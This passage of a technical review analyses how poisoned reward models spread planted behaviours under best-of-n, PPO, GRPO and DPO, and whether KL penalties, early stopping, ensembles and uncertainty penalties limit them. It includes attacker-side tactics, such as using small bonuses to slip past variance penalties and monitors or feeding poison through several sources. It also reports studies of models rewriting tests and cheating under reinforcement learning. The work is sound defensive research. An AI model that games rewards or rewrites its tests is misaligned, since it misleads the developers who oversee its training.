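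With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the methods, and β is not the KL weight. Both curves rise and then fall. Best-of-n's gain returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak, and PPO's does so at about 7.4 times its own peak KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

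PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. The KL of best-of-n grows roughly with the logarithm of n, while the KL of PPO without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A policy can drift without affecting the reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot at a low KL.

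A planted behaviour is a targeted change, so PPO's inefficiency gives only partial protection. If half of a 2.5-nat KL came from drift unrelated to the planted behaviour, the maximum share of poisoned outputs in the first example would fall from 46% to 26%, still about eight times the share under best-of-32.

When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike. PPO's gold reward was lower at first for the same proxy score, but later reached a higher peak.

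Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve gold reward. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The errors in their proxies were accidental, and average gold reward is a poor measure of poisoning because a behaviour in 3% of outputs might barely change it.

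*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO curve also fitted DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to the comparison using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and compared best-of-n with exponential tilting, which they approximated by reweighting the same samples. They tuned each method to its highest gold reward. This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference pairs, a relationship that fit both methods almost equally well (R² of 0.992 and 0.991 with the smallest proxy). The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

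The tilted policy could choose only from the sampled responses, so the comparison provides little evidence about very rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in one in a million responses, more than 99% of prompts would have no example of it among the 8,192 responses sampled for each.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data, so that ten times as much data allows about 2.3 more nats. This makes sense for random errors, which average out. But if an attacker poisons the same share of the larger dataset, the bonus does not average out. Raising the limit from 2.5 to 4.8 nats then raises the highest possible share of poisoned outputs from 46% to 77%.

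### When best-of-n approaches the KL optimum

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n and the KL optimum become nearly the same policy for very long responses, if tokens are independent and the reward is a sum of one score per token. For a KL limit of K, the matching number of samples is e^K. The paper also proves that any policy within the KL limit whose expected reward is within ε of the optimum has a KL divergence of at most ε/β from the optimal policy, where β is the penalty weight that gives that optimum.

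*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to tokens that depend on a limited number of earlier ones. It proves that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by response length, goes to zero.

That guarantee is too weak to rule out large differences in a rare behaviour. In the example with a bonus of five standard deviations, the behaviour appeared in 34% of outputs under tilting and 3.1% under best-of-32. This difference contributes only 0.3 nats to the divergence between the policies, or 0.003 per token in a 100-token response. The matching n also becomes impractical for long responses, since at 0.025 nats per token, n is 12 for 100 tokens but about 70 billion for 1,000.

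A planted bonus may also violate the assumption that the reward is a sum of separate scores for each token. For example, the model could earn the whole bonus for one sentence of praise for a company. A bonus for each exclamation mark would fit the assumption better.

For a single draw instead of a long sequence, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find that the two policies coincide exactly when the gap between a score and the maximum follows an exponential distribution with mean β(n−1), where β is again the KL weight. A rare behaviour with a large bonus breaks this condition because its scores form a small cluster above all the others.

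### The effect of other prompts

Under the KL optimum, two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds. Best-of-n also preserves these odds if it breaks ties at random. Gradient training can change them because learning on one prompt affects the others.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measured this effect with a tiny transformer that multiplied single digits. For each of 64 prompts, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The number of prompts that shared the same wrong answer varied across runs, while the checker's error rate stayed fixed. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted responses.

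When every prompt had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 prompts shared the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, although five of the ten runs finished below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points when the prompts shared an answer, and it increased in all ten runs. GRPO with sampled responses also clearly amplified the shared answer. In a control with separate parameters for each prompt, the number of prompts sharing the answer made almost no difference.

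This happens because training raises the wrong answer's probability on all prompts each time the checker accepts it on one, and lowers it each time the checker rejects it. Something similar may happen with a poisoned reward model. If it rewards praise for a company on every prompt, the updates reinforce one another. If it rewards harmful answers only after a trigger, training on ordinary prompts can work against the attack. But a large language model may learn to treat triggered prompts differently from ordinary ones, which would weaken this protection. Best-of-n at use time doesn't change the model, so prompts don't affect one another.

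### Bias that comes with good answers

Selection can also amplify a behaviour that the judges do not want. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, on some prompts, its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's own answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting preference pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. With human judges, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

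When two answers had similar content, the judge, GPT-4.1, chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on these pairs scored answers with the keyword an average of 0.61 points higher than similar answers without it.

PPO and DPO both raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to 100%, while best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. These results don't compare the methods at equal pressure, since PPO ran until the rate levelled off and best-of-n stopped at n = 16. Raising the share from 19% to 100% requires a KL of at least 1.6, slightly less than the 1.8 that the usual formula gives for best-of-16. A policy could therefore reach 100% without exceeding best-of-16's KL, but PPO's KL may have been much higher.

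Hahm and colleagues tested nine other biases only with best-of-n: propaganda for sexism, populism and militarism; promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike; and the model's tendencies to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its own reasoning. All nine became more common as n grew.

Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Four outside reward models scored answers without the keyword higher when the content was similar, but best-of-n with these models still selected answers with the keyword more often as n grew, because those answers were better. The increase depended on this difference in quality. Best-of-16 raised the keyword's frequency from 11% to 33% when answers with it were only slightly better, but did not raise it when quality was about equal.

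To separate the reward model's bias from the policy's, Hahm and colleagues also applied PPO with biased reward models to two policies in which the keyword was not linked to quality. At the checkpoints with the best answers, keyword use had risen from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B. These increases are much smaller than in the main experiment, which suggests that the policy's own bias caused much of the amplification there, although the models and stopping points also differed.

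They also tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. Under PPO, InfoRM, which tries to filter out irrelevant features, limited the keyword to 59% of answers, and RRM, which uses data augmentation for the same purpose, limited it to 67%. But the answers also improved less, with win rates of 64% and 70% against the original policy. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the win rate exceeded 90%, but the keyword appeared in every answer. Under best-of-n, the keyword became more common at nearly the same rate with all three.

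When new preferences were collected after each round of training, the keyword was spreading much more slowly by the fifth round. Most new pairs had it in both answers by then, so they no longer trained the reward model to prefer it. The quality of the answers also improved more slowly.

### What the indirect comparisons support

No published experiment appears to put one poisoned reward model through PPO, GRPO and best-of-n. Sanderson and colleagues used PPO but left out GRPO.

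The closest experiment is by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*. They added preference pairs that favoured bold text and lists, equal to 0.7% and 1.4% of a filtered dataset. When only the formatting differed, the resulting reward model preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80%, up from 57.5% and 51%. They used this reward model for offline DPO, iterative DPO, PPO and best-of-n, but not GRPO.

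Iterative DPO produced far more of the favoured formatting than offline DPO with the same number of reward-model queries. Its first round, on 20,000 prompts, had about as much effect as offline DPO on 60,000. PPO also produced more of this formatting than offline DPO. However, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did not match the KL. Iterative DPO reset its reference policy each round, and PPO started with a KL weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for offline DPO.

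Attacks with triggers give a different ranking. *GREAT* (2025) found the same preference poisoning slightly less effective with PPO than with DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that carefully selecting the poisoned pairs helps the attacker only with DPO. A likely reason is that models already use bold text and lists often, so PPO can reinforce them from the start, whereas it may have to search for harmful answers.

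Baumgärtner and colleagues attacked models through repeated best-of-n training and succeeded at lower poison rates than Rando and Tramèr did with PPO. But they also poisoned the fine-tuning data and had a different target, so the lower rates do not show that best-of-n is easier to attack than PPO.

The evidence supports a ranking only in particular cases. Long PPO training can pass on more corruption than a single best-of-n selection when the target behaviour is common, but if the behaviour is rare, best-of-n can pass on more until PPO has drawn enough samples. GRPO's place in the ranking is based mainly on calculation. An experiment could test it by training with a small and a large planted bonus, and counting how often the target behaviour appears when the three methods reach the same average KL.

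## Can a poisoned reward take over late in training, after clean gains level off?

The ranking of the three methods at one level of KL could change with further training. One hypothesis is that a rare poisoned feature takes over late. Training would first spread improvements that are common and well rewarded, such as answering the question the user asked. Once every response had these improvements, the poisoned feature would still make some responses score higher than others, so it would supply the remaining gradient and spread after the useful learning was over.

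### A model with two features

Suppose a response can have a clean feature worth 1 point and, independently, a poisoned feature worth 0.5. The policy has one logit θ for each feature, which then appears with frequency f = 1/(1+e^(−θ)). With exact gradients and very small steps, the logit of a feature with bonus b rises at the rate b·f(1−f), so its frequency follows the rule given earlier for a single rewarded response:

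$$\frac{df}{dt}=b\,f^2(1-f)^2.$$

The clean feature starts in 30% of responses and reaches 90% at time 17. The poisoned feature starts in 1% and has only reached 1.1% by then, but it passes 50% near time 216 and 90% near time 243. The clean logit initially rises 42 times as fast as the poisoned one, but by time 112, when 99% of responses have the clean feature, the two rise equally fast. The average reward climbs to about 1, stays there for more than a hundred units of time, and then climbs towards 1.5.

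The clean feature has no influence on the poisoned one, although the result looks like what the hypothesis predicts. The clean feature's frequency does not appear in the poisoned feature's equation, so the takeover would come at time 216 even without the clean feature. It comes late only because the poisoned feature starts out rare.

GRPO changes this, because it divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. With f_c and f_p for the clean and poisoned frequencies, the poisoned feature now spreads at the rate

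$$\frac{df_p}{dt}=\frac{b\,f_p^2(1-f_p)^2}{\sqrt{f_c(1-f_c)+b^2f_p(1-f_p)}}.$$

While responses differ in the clean feature, the first term under the root is large and holds the poisoned feature back. As the clean feature becomes universal, that term vanishes, b cancels, and the speed becomes

$$\big(f_p(1-f_p)\big)^{3/2}.$$

The table shows when the poisoned feature reaches 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation also raises the effective learning rate, so only the last two columns can be compared directly.

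| Poisoned bonus | No division | Division, clean feature starts at 30% | Division, clean feature already universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 216 | 39 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 2,164 | 98 | 20 |

The size of the bonus still affects when the takeover happens in the middle column, because the clean feature's variance fades slowly. But with a bonus one tenth the size, the takeover takes only 2.5 times as long, rather than 10 times.

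These figures assume unlimited samples. When the feature's frequency is 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no poisoned response, and a lone poisoned response has an advantage of at most 2.65 instead of about 10. With clean scores tied, going from 1% to 50% then takes about 44 units instead of 20, again regardless of the bonus's size. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that if software divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's own, each group's weight is proportional to its share of the reward variance. A group whose rewards differ only by a tiny bonus then has little weight until the rest of the batch has saturated too.

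Division also makes training noisier as responses become more alike. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's gradient on a prompt has a lower bound that grows as the inverse of the reward variance.

### When the clean signal runs out

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, call the loss of clean gradient "signal exhaustion". They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 math problems, using a reward rule that checked the final answer. The share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as more groups became uniformly correct. Accuracy on a set of competition problems peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090.

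They also tested adding a second signal, normalized separately among the correct answers in each group so that it stayed active when all eight were correct. With a language model's scores for reasoning quality, accuracy rose to 51.3%. With random scores, the model did worse than under ordinary GRPO and deteriorated late in training. With response length, accuracy briefly reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. The length result resembles the hypothesis, since an irrelevant feature did most of its damage late, when it was often the only remaining difference in reward between answers. But nobody planted the preference for length, and longer answers may have been harmful in themselves.

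Developers have a reason to add a learned score at this stage. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained two Qwen3 models only on problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised the average over eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for the 1.7B model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for the 4B model. Adding a reward model's score to the correctness reward raised these results to 29.6 and 40.2. In all-correct groups, the learned score then decides what GRPO reinforces. A badly chosen signal can do harm, as when a reward for varied reasoning left both models slightly worse than before training.

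Some groups have tied rewards from the first step. In *TSPO* (2026), which trained a 7B model to answer questions by searching, at least 40% of groups contained only wrong answers throughout training, while all-correct groups gradually replaced mixed ones. A planted bonus could dominate the all-wrong groups long before clean gains level off. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found a similar loss of signal in models that operate phone apps, most severely on tasks where the models nearly always succeeded.

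A monitor that counts groups with nearly identical rewards could miss a takeover by the poisoned reward. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracks the share of groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold, typically 10⁻⁶. Across 245 training configurations, the early value of this measure explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But if eight responses earn the same reward except for a poisoned bonus of 0.01 on one, the standard deviation is 0.0033. The monitor would count that group as healthy, even though its entire gradient comes from the poison.

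### When reward hacking starts

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to a controlled test of a planted bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from a language model judge, and added 0.5 points whenever a response had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. They tested each feature on two datasets. They judged that hacking had begun at the training step by which the total score had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses.

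Hacking began in six of the eight runs, at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. After that, the total score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two runs, the feature was uncommon in the dataset and hacking never began. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect it would have begun with much longer training.

Self-praise had the latest onsets, and in the first 60 steps it had appeared more often in responses that failed the task. Clean training may have suppressed it at first, as the hypothesis would suggest. But features that were at least about as common in successful responses as in failed ones spread by step 116, so a planted feature that is compatible with good answers may spread before clean gains level off.

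Tests with different bonus sizes give some support to the normalized model. When the bonus rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the rewarded words reached 20% of responses at step 80 instead of step 139. Without normalization, the wait should have been less than a third as long. Going from 20% to 60% took 29 steps with the smallest bonus and 20 with the largest. The fixed layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the layout, which the model produced correctly only 66% of the time when asked to. The difficulty explains why the layout spread slowly, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why a larger bonus did not help.

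Tan and colleagues saw a more sudden failure when they replaced the correctness reward with the scores for reasoning. Accuracy rose to 44% over the first 300 steps. Answers then became much longer and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, as the reward reached its maximum. They propose a feedback loop in which an overlong wrong answer sometimes received a good score, GRPO reinforced it, and later groups contained more such answers.

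*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a slower decline. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B using a weaker judge that graded answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers to other questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then, the reward on the training questions was close to its maximum, so few differences in reward were left to learn from.

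In one of their comparisons, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's responses differ lowered the average late score from the stronger judge on medical questions from 28.2% to 27.0%. The best checkpoint scored 31.0%, almost as high as without the method, so the damage came after the peak. This may be because the criteria that still separate responses late in training are the ones the policy is learning to exploit. But the difference is small, and the flaws in the reward were accidental rather than planted.

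Other studies found reward hacking well before clean gains levelled off. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models tried to rewrite the tests for their code, stopped after about ten steps, and began cheating again with a better method from about step 25, when they were still solving few of the problems honestly. In *Predictable GRPO* (2026), two models trained with groups of four responses improved more slowly on held-out problems than on the training reward throughout the run, with no abrupt change near the end.

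Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) saw both patterns in *Countdown-Code*. They fine-tuned models on 15,600 solutions to arithmetic puzzles, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then applied GRPO. Several models began cheating within 100 steps. Some started after their honest performance levelled off, while others abandoned correct solutions they could already produce. In a separate test, three small models began cheating earlier when the share of cheating examples was higher. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only the timing, as in the model without normalization. The two Qwen models also ended with less cheating when the share was lowest.

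*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), the largest study of timing, covers 325 GRPO runs on coding problems. The researchers define onset as the first step at which half of the sampled responses cheat. Sampling more responses per prompt could make onset earlier, but a higher initial rate of cheating did not always do so. Because of random variation, the median onset of five runs differed from the median of five repeat runs by 24% on average. Starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when correct answers are rarer and compete less with cheating.

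That is almost the opposite of the hypothesis, because cheating takes over when few responses succeed without it. In these tasks, a cheating solution earns the same reward as a correct one, so it gains no advantage in a group where every other response is correct. A planted bonus for praising a company is added to the reward for a correct answer, so responses that praise the company still score higher than those that don't, even when every response in the group is correct.

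The strongest evidence against an inevitable takeover comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), which doubled training on easy coding problems from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no change in the rate of cheating. Long training on problems the model can solve is evidently not enough to make a loophole spread. But the same distinction limits this evidence. If the model could use the loophole only instead of solving the problem honestly, the result does not rule out a late takeover by a bonus that a good answer can also earn.

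### Three other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation for a late takeover is that a rare behaviour needs many samples to spread, regardless of clean progress, as in the model without normalization. This would explain why Rando and Tramèr's attack with 3% poison needed a second pass over the prompts. It also fits the round-by-round growth in *Best-of-Venom*, where training didn't use group advantages, so the growth can't have come from those advantages losing their clean signal.

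The poisoned reward might also take over once the policy has drifted far enough from the reference, whether or not clean gains have leveled off. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, PPO keeps moving the policy away from the reference.

The reward model could also become less accurate as the policy starts to write text unlike the preference data. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the usual rise and fall in quality partly to features that accompany good answers in the preference data but not elsewhere. Once the policy finds the strongest of these features, the gradient keeps pushing it in that direction. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides indirect support by comparing resets of the reference policy with a gradual reduction of β that had the same theoretical optimum in every round.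 The resets worked better, according to the paper because they kept the policy close to text that the reward model scores accurately.

This last explanation fits accidental errors better than planted ones. The attacker puts the target behaviour into the preference data, so the reward model can give the bonus from the first step.

The explanations make different predictions:

- If exhaustion is the cause, a GRPO run that starts with the clean improvements already learned should show an earlier takeover, at time 20 instead of 39 in the model. Exposure alone predicts no change, provided both runs start with the same rate of the poisoned behaviour.
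- Adding hard prompts partway through should slow the poison if exhaustion is the cause, because clean differences return to the batch.
- If drift is the cause, takeovers should come at a similar KL in runs with different prompts, even if the clean scores level off at different times.
- If the reward model is failing on unfamiliar text, its errors should grow on newly sampled responses. The score gap between matched responses with and without the planted feature could stay the same.

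Wang, Hao and colleagues' set-up would suit these tests, because the experimenter sets the bonus and records the clean score separately.

### When a KL penalty or early stopping helps

With an ordinary KL penalty, the odds of each feature in the model settle at exp(b/β) times their starting value. The table compares this with a run that has no penalty or normalization and is stopped when the clean feature reaches the same level.

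| β | Clean feature | Poisoned feature with the penalty | Poisoned feature with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 90% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 98.5% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 60% | 99.98% |

Early stopping is better in the first two rows because a rare feature has had little time to spread. It fails in the last row because gaining the final fraction of a percent of clean performance takes longer than the whole takeover. A developer who accepts slightly less than perfect clean performance avoids most of the poison's effect.

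Under GRPO, the penalty also weakens as clean scores converge. On prompts where clean scores tie, with groups of eight and β = 0.5, the share of responses with the poisoned feature settles at about 33%, compared with 2.7% under the ordinary optimum. A β that looked safe while clean scores varied may therefore become unsafe later in the same run.

Experiments support the idea that the KL penalty limits drift. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), runs with a well-tuned penalty stayed stable. Without a reference policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter model eventually overoptimized its reward even when PPO's clipping range was as small as 10⁻⁴.

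However, a penalty leaves the faulty reward in place, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. The penalty also preserves whatever the starting model does. In Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment, when each prompt had its own wrong answer, training without a penalty made wrong answers rarer. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. If the starting model already shows the target behaviour often, a strong penalty helps preserve it.

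Early stopping requires a way to detect when to stop. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training Llama 2 7B when a detector found signs of reward hacking, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained with a KL penalty. Yang, Guo and colleagues needed a judge that cost 20 times as much as the one used in training to find when quality peaked.

Developers can't reliably detect a takeover from the training reward. With a planted bonus of 0.5, they would see the reward climb again after a long plateau. With a bonus of 0.01, a complete takeover adds only 0.01 to the average reward, yet under GRPO it can happen almost as fast as with the larger bonus once clean scores tie. Developers would have to count the target behaviour directly, which requires knowing what to look for.

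## Do ensembles, uncertainty penalties and bounded rewards dilute the poison?

Developers who do not know what an attacker has planted can still try to make the reward harder to exploit by combining several reward models into an ensemble, lowering a score when the models disagree, or capping the reward for a response. Researchers developed these methods for accidental errors, which often differ from one reward model to the next, but poisoned preference data can give every model the same error. Most experiments with these methods used ordinary reward models or labels swapped at random, so their effect on a planted bonus must mostly be calculated rather than taken from experimental results.

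### One poisoned member or five

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores R₁, …, R_K of K reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

$$\bar R=\frac1K\sum_i R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \bar R-\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_i\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2$$

Suppose m of the K models give the target behaviour a bonus Δ, and the models agree about everything else. The mean reduces the bonus to mΔ/K. The minimum removes it completely unless m = K. The variance rule changes it to

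$$\frac{m}{K}\,\Delta-\lambda\,\frac{m}{K}\Big(1-\frac{m}{K}\Big)\Delta^2.$$

The table gives the combined bonus for five models, with Δ = 2 and λ = 1.

| Poisoned models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a base rate of one in a thousand and β = 0.2, the KL-optimal policy shows the behaviour in 96% of outputs if the bonus is 2, in 0.7% if it is 0.4, and in 0.03% if it is −0.24. So one poisoned model in five does little damage under any of the rules, but if all five are poisoned, they do as much damage as one poisoned model used alone.

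Whether the variance rule cancels a poisoned model's bonus depends on λ and the size of the bonus. At λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n, a bonus of 2 in one model leaves a combined bonus of 0.08, compared with −0.24 at λ = 1. An attacker can also gain by using a smaller bonus, because the penalty grows with the square of the disagreement. At λ = 1, a bonus of 0.6 in one model still leaves a combined bonus of about 0.06.

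Taking the minimum can fail because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score gaps, so two equally good reward models can differ by a constant. If the poisoned model scores every response to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do, its score is always the minimum, and the policy receives the full bonus of 2. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

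An ensemble therefore helps only if some of its members learned from data the attacker did not corrupt. Splitting a corrupted dataset at random gives every member some of the attacker's pairs. In the company-praise example, each of five random splits would contain about 210 wins for praise and 10 losses, so each model would still learn a bonus of ln 21. The developer would have to split the data by source, so that all of the attacker's pairs go to the same model. That model would learn a larger bonus, about ln 101 or 4.6, but the other four would learn none, so taking the minimum of the five rewards would remove the bonus.

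An attacker who supplies data through several sources can defeat this defence. The defence also leaves each model with a fifth of the data. Coste and colleagues gave every ensemble member the full dataset because reward models trained on less data performed worse.

### Ensembles that share their data

The five reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in their random seeds. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and most of the reward models had 44 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preference labels and served as the true reward. In one version, the researchers swapped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators.

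With swapped labels, picking the best of up to 12,500 samples gave a true reward up to about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model. The minimum and variance rules also kept the true reward from falling as the number of samples grew, but the mean did not. Under PPO, the same two rules prevented overoptimization when combined with a KL weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final quality.

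Relying on an ensemble to justify a weaker KL penalty could backfire if the data contain a planted preference. Every member of the ensemble would learn that preference, and the developer, reassured by the ensemble, might lower β from 0.2 to 0.01. For a behaviour with a base rate p of one in a thousand, this would lower the takeover threshold β ln(1/p) from 1.4 points to 0.07.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that even accidental errors are often shared by the whole ensemble. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times on every task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two models with different pretraining ranked different samples first out of 16 more than half the time.

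The more varied ensemble did better on a summarization task. Best-of-n with a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed reached 87.3%, and one that varied the pretraining reached 90%.

Ensembling did not remove errors that every member shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after RLHF with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. On the summarization task, the policy trained with an ensemble wrote summaries about twice as long as before. When the reward measured factual accuracy, policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

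Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can underestimate their uncertainty about text far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. A planted behaviour should cause even less disagreement, because it appears in the training data with consistent labels, which is also why the members agree about genuine preferences.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that is optimal for the biased average reward. Adding more members trained on the same poisoned data therefore gives a more precise estimate of the wrong reward. To reduce compute, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three reward models with one model with three output layers, and obtained similar true reward under PPO. But all three outputs depend on the same internal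 features, so a planted feature could easily affect them all.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models into one. This works only if the models start from the same pretrained network. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single member, whereas an ordinary ensemble runs every member on each response.

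They also swapped 25% of the training labels and compared a reward model with averaged weights to an ensemble with averaged scores. The weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the swapped labels and predicted preferences better on new kinds of summaries. It also gave better results in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment without swapped labels, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time.

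Their explanation also shows why WARM may preserve deliberate poison. In a simplified two-layer model, suppose each training run learns a feature with probability p. Averaging the scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging the parameters, as WARM does, gives it a weight proportional to p². If one run in five memorizes a particular mistake, its weight falls from 0.2 to 0.04. But if every run learns a planted preference, such as favouring company praise, p is 1 and the weight stays at 1. This fits Hahm and colleagues' result, in which a model trained using PPO with WARM still put the keyword in every answer.

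Even random swaps can create an error that all members share. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped up to half of the labels in an Anthropic preference dataset. Swapping 10% lowered one reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the reward models relied more on length as more labels were swapped, and the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half swapped. An ensemble trained on such data might cancel its members' individual mistakes but keep their shared preference for long answers.

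### Comparing the reward with an outside score

An uncertainty penalty works better against poison if the second opinion comes from separate data. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use this idea for image generators. They compare the training reward R with two other reward models, R₁ and R₂, and measure uncertainty as

$$U(x)=w\big(R(x)\big)-\tfrac12\Big[w\big(R_1(x)\big)+w\big(R_2(x)\big)\Big],$$

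where w is the share of the batch that an image outscores. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 45% on average according to the other models has an uncertainty of 0.5. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch.

In one test, an unpoisoned training reward measured how accurately Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew requested text. Without a KL penalty, GRPO raised this accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93 in 600 steps, but a separate image-quality score fell from 9.70 to 8.11. GARDO reached an accuracy of 0.92 with a quality score of 9.75.

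If the two other models were clean, GARDO would probably flag a rare planted behaviour, because only the training reward would rank it highly. But it would leave the planted bonus in place and add only a KL penalty. At the β of 0.04 used in the experiments, a bonus above about 0.28 lets a behaviour with a base rate of one in a thousand take over, even if every sample showing it is penalised. Once the behaviour appears in 30% of samples, penalising 10% of the batch misses at least two thirds of the samples that show it. GARDO also resets the reference policy periodically, so behaviour that has already spread becomes part of the new reference.

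Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, directly reduce the influence of a suspicious score. They score each response twice, subtract one score from the other, and standardize the difference to get S. The response then has a reliability weight of

$$w=\exp\big(-\lambda\,\max(0,\,S-q)\big),$$

where q is the largest difference that they tolerate without a reduction.

They apply this weight before computing the group's mean and spread, because reducing one response's advantage afterwards does not correct the others. Suppose one response in a group of eight has a false bonus, the other seven tie, and the false score has a reliability of 0.05. If GRPO normalizes first and then applies the weight, the poisoned response's advantage falls from 2.65 to 0.13, but the other seven each keep an advantage of −0.38. STAR-GRPO limits the poisoned response's advantage to 0.05 and keeps the others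 within 0.01 of zero.

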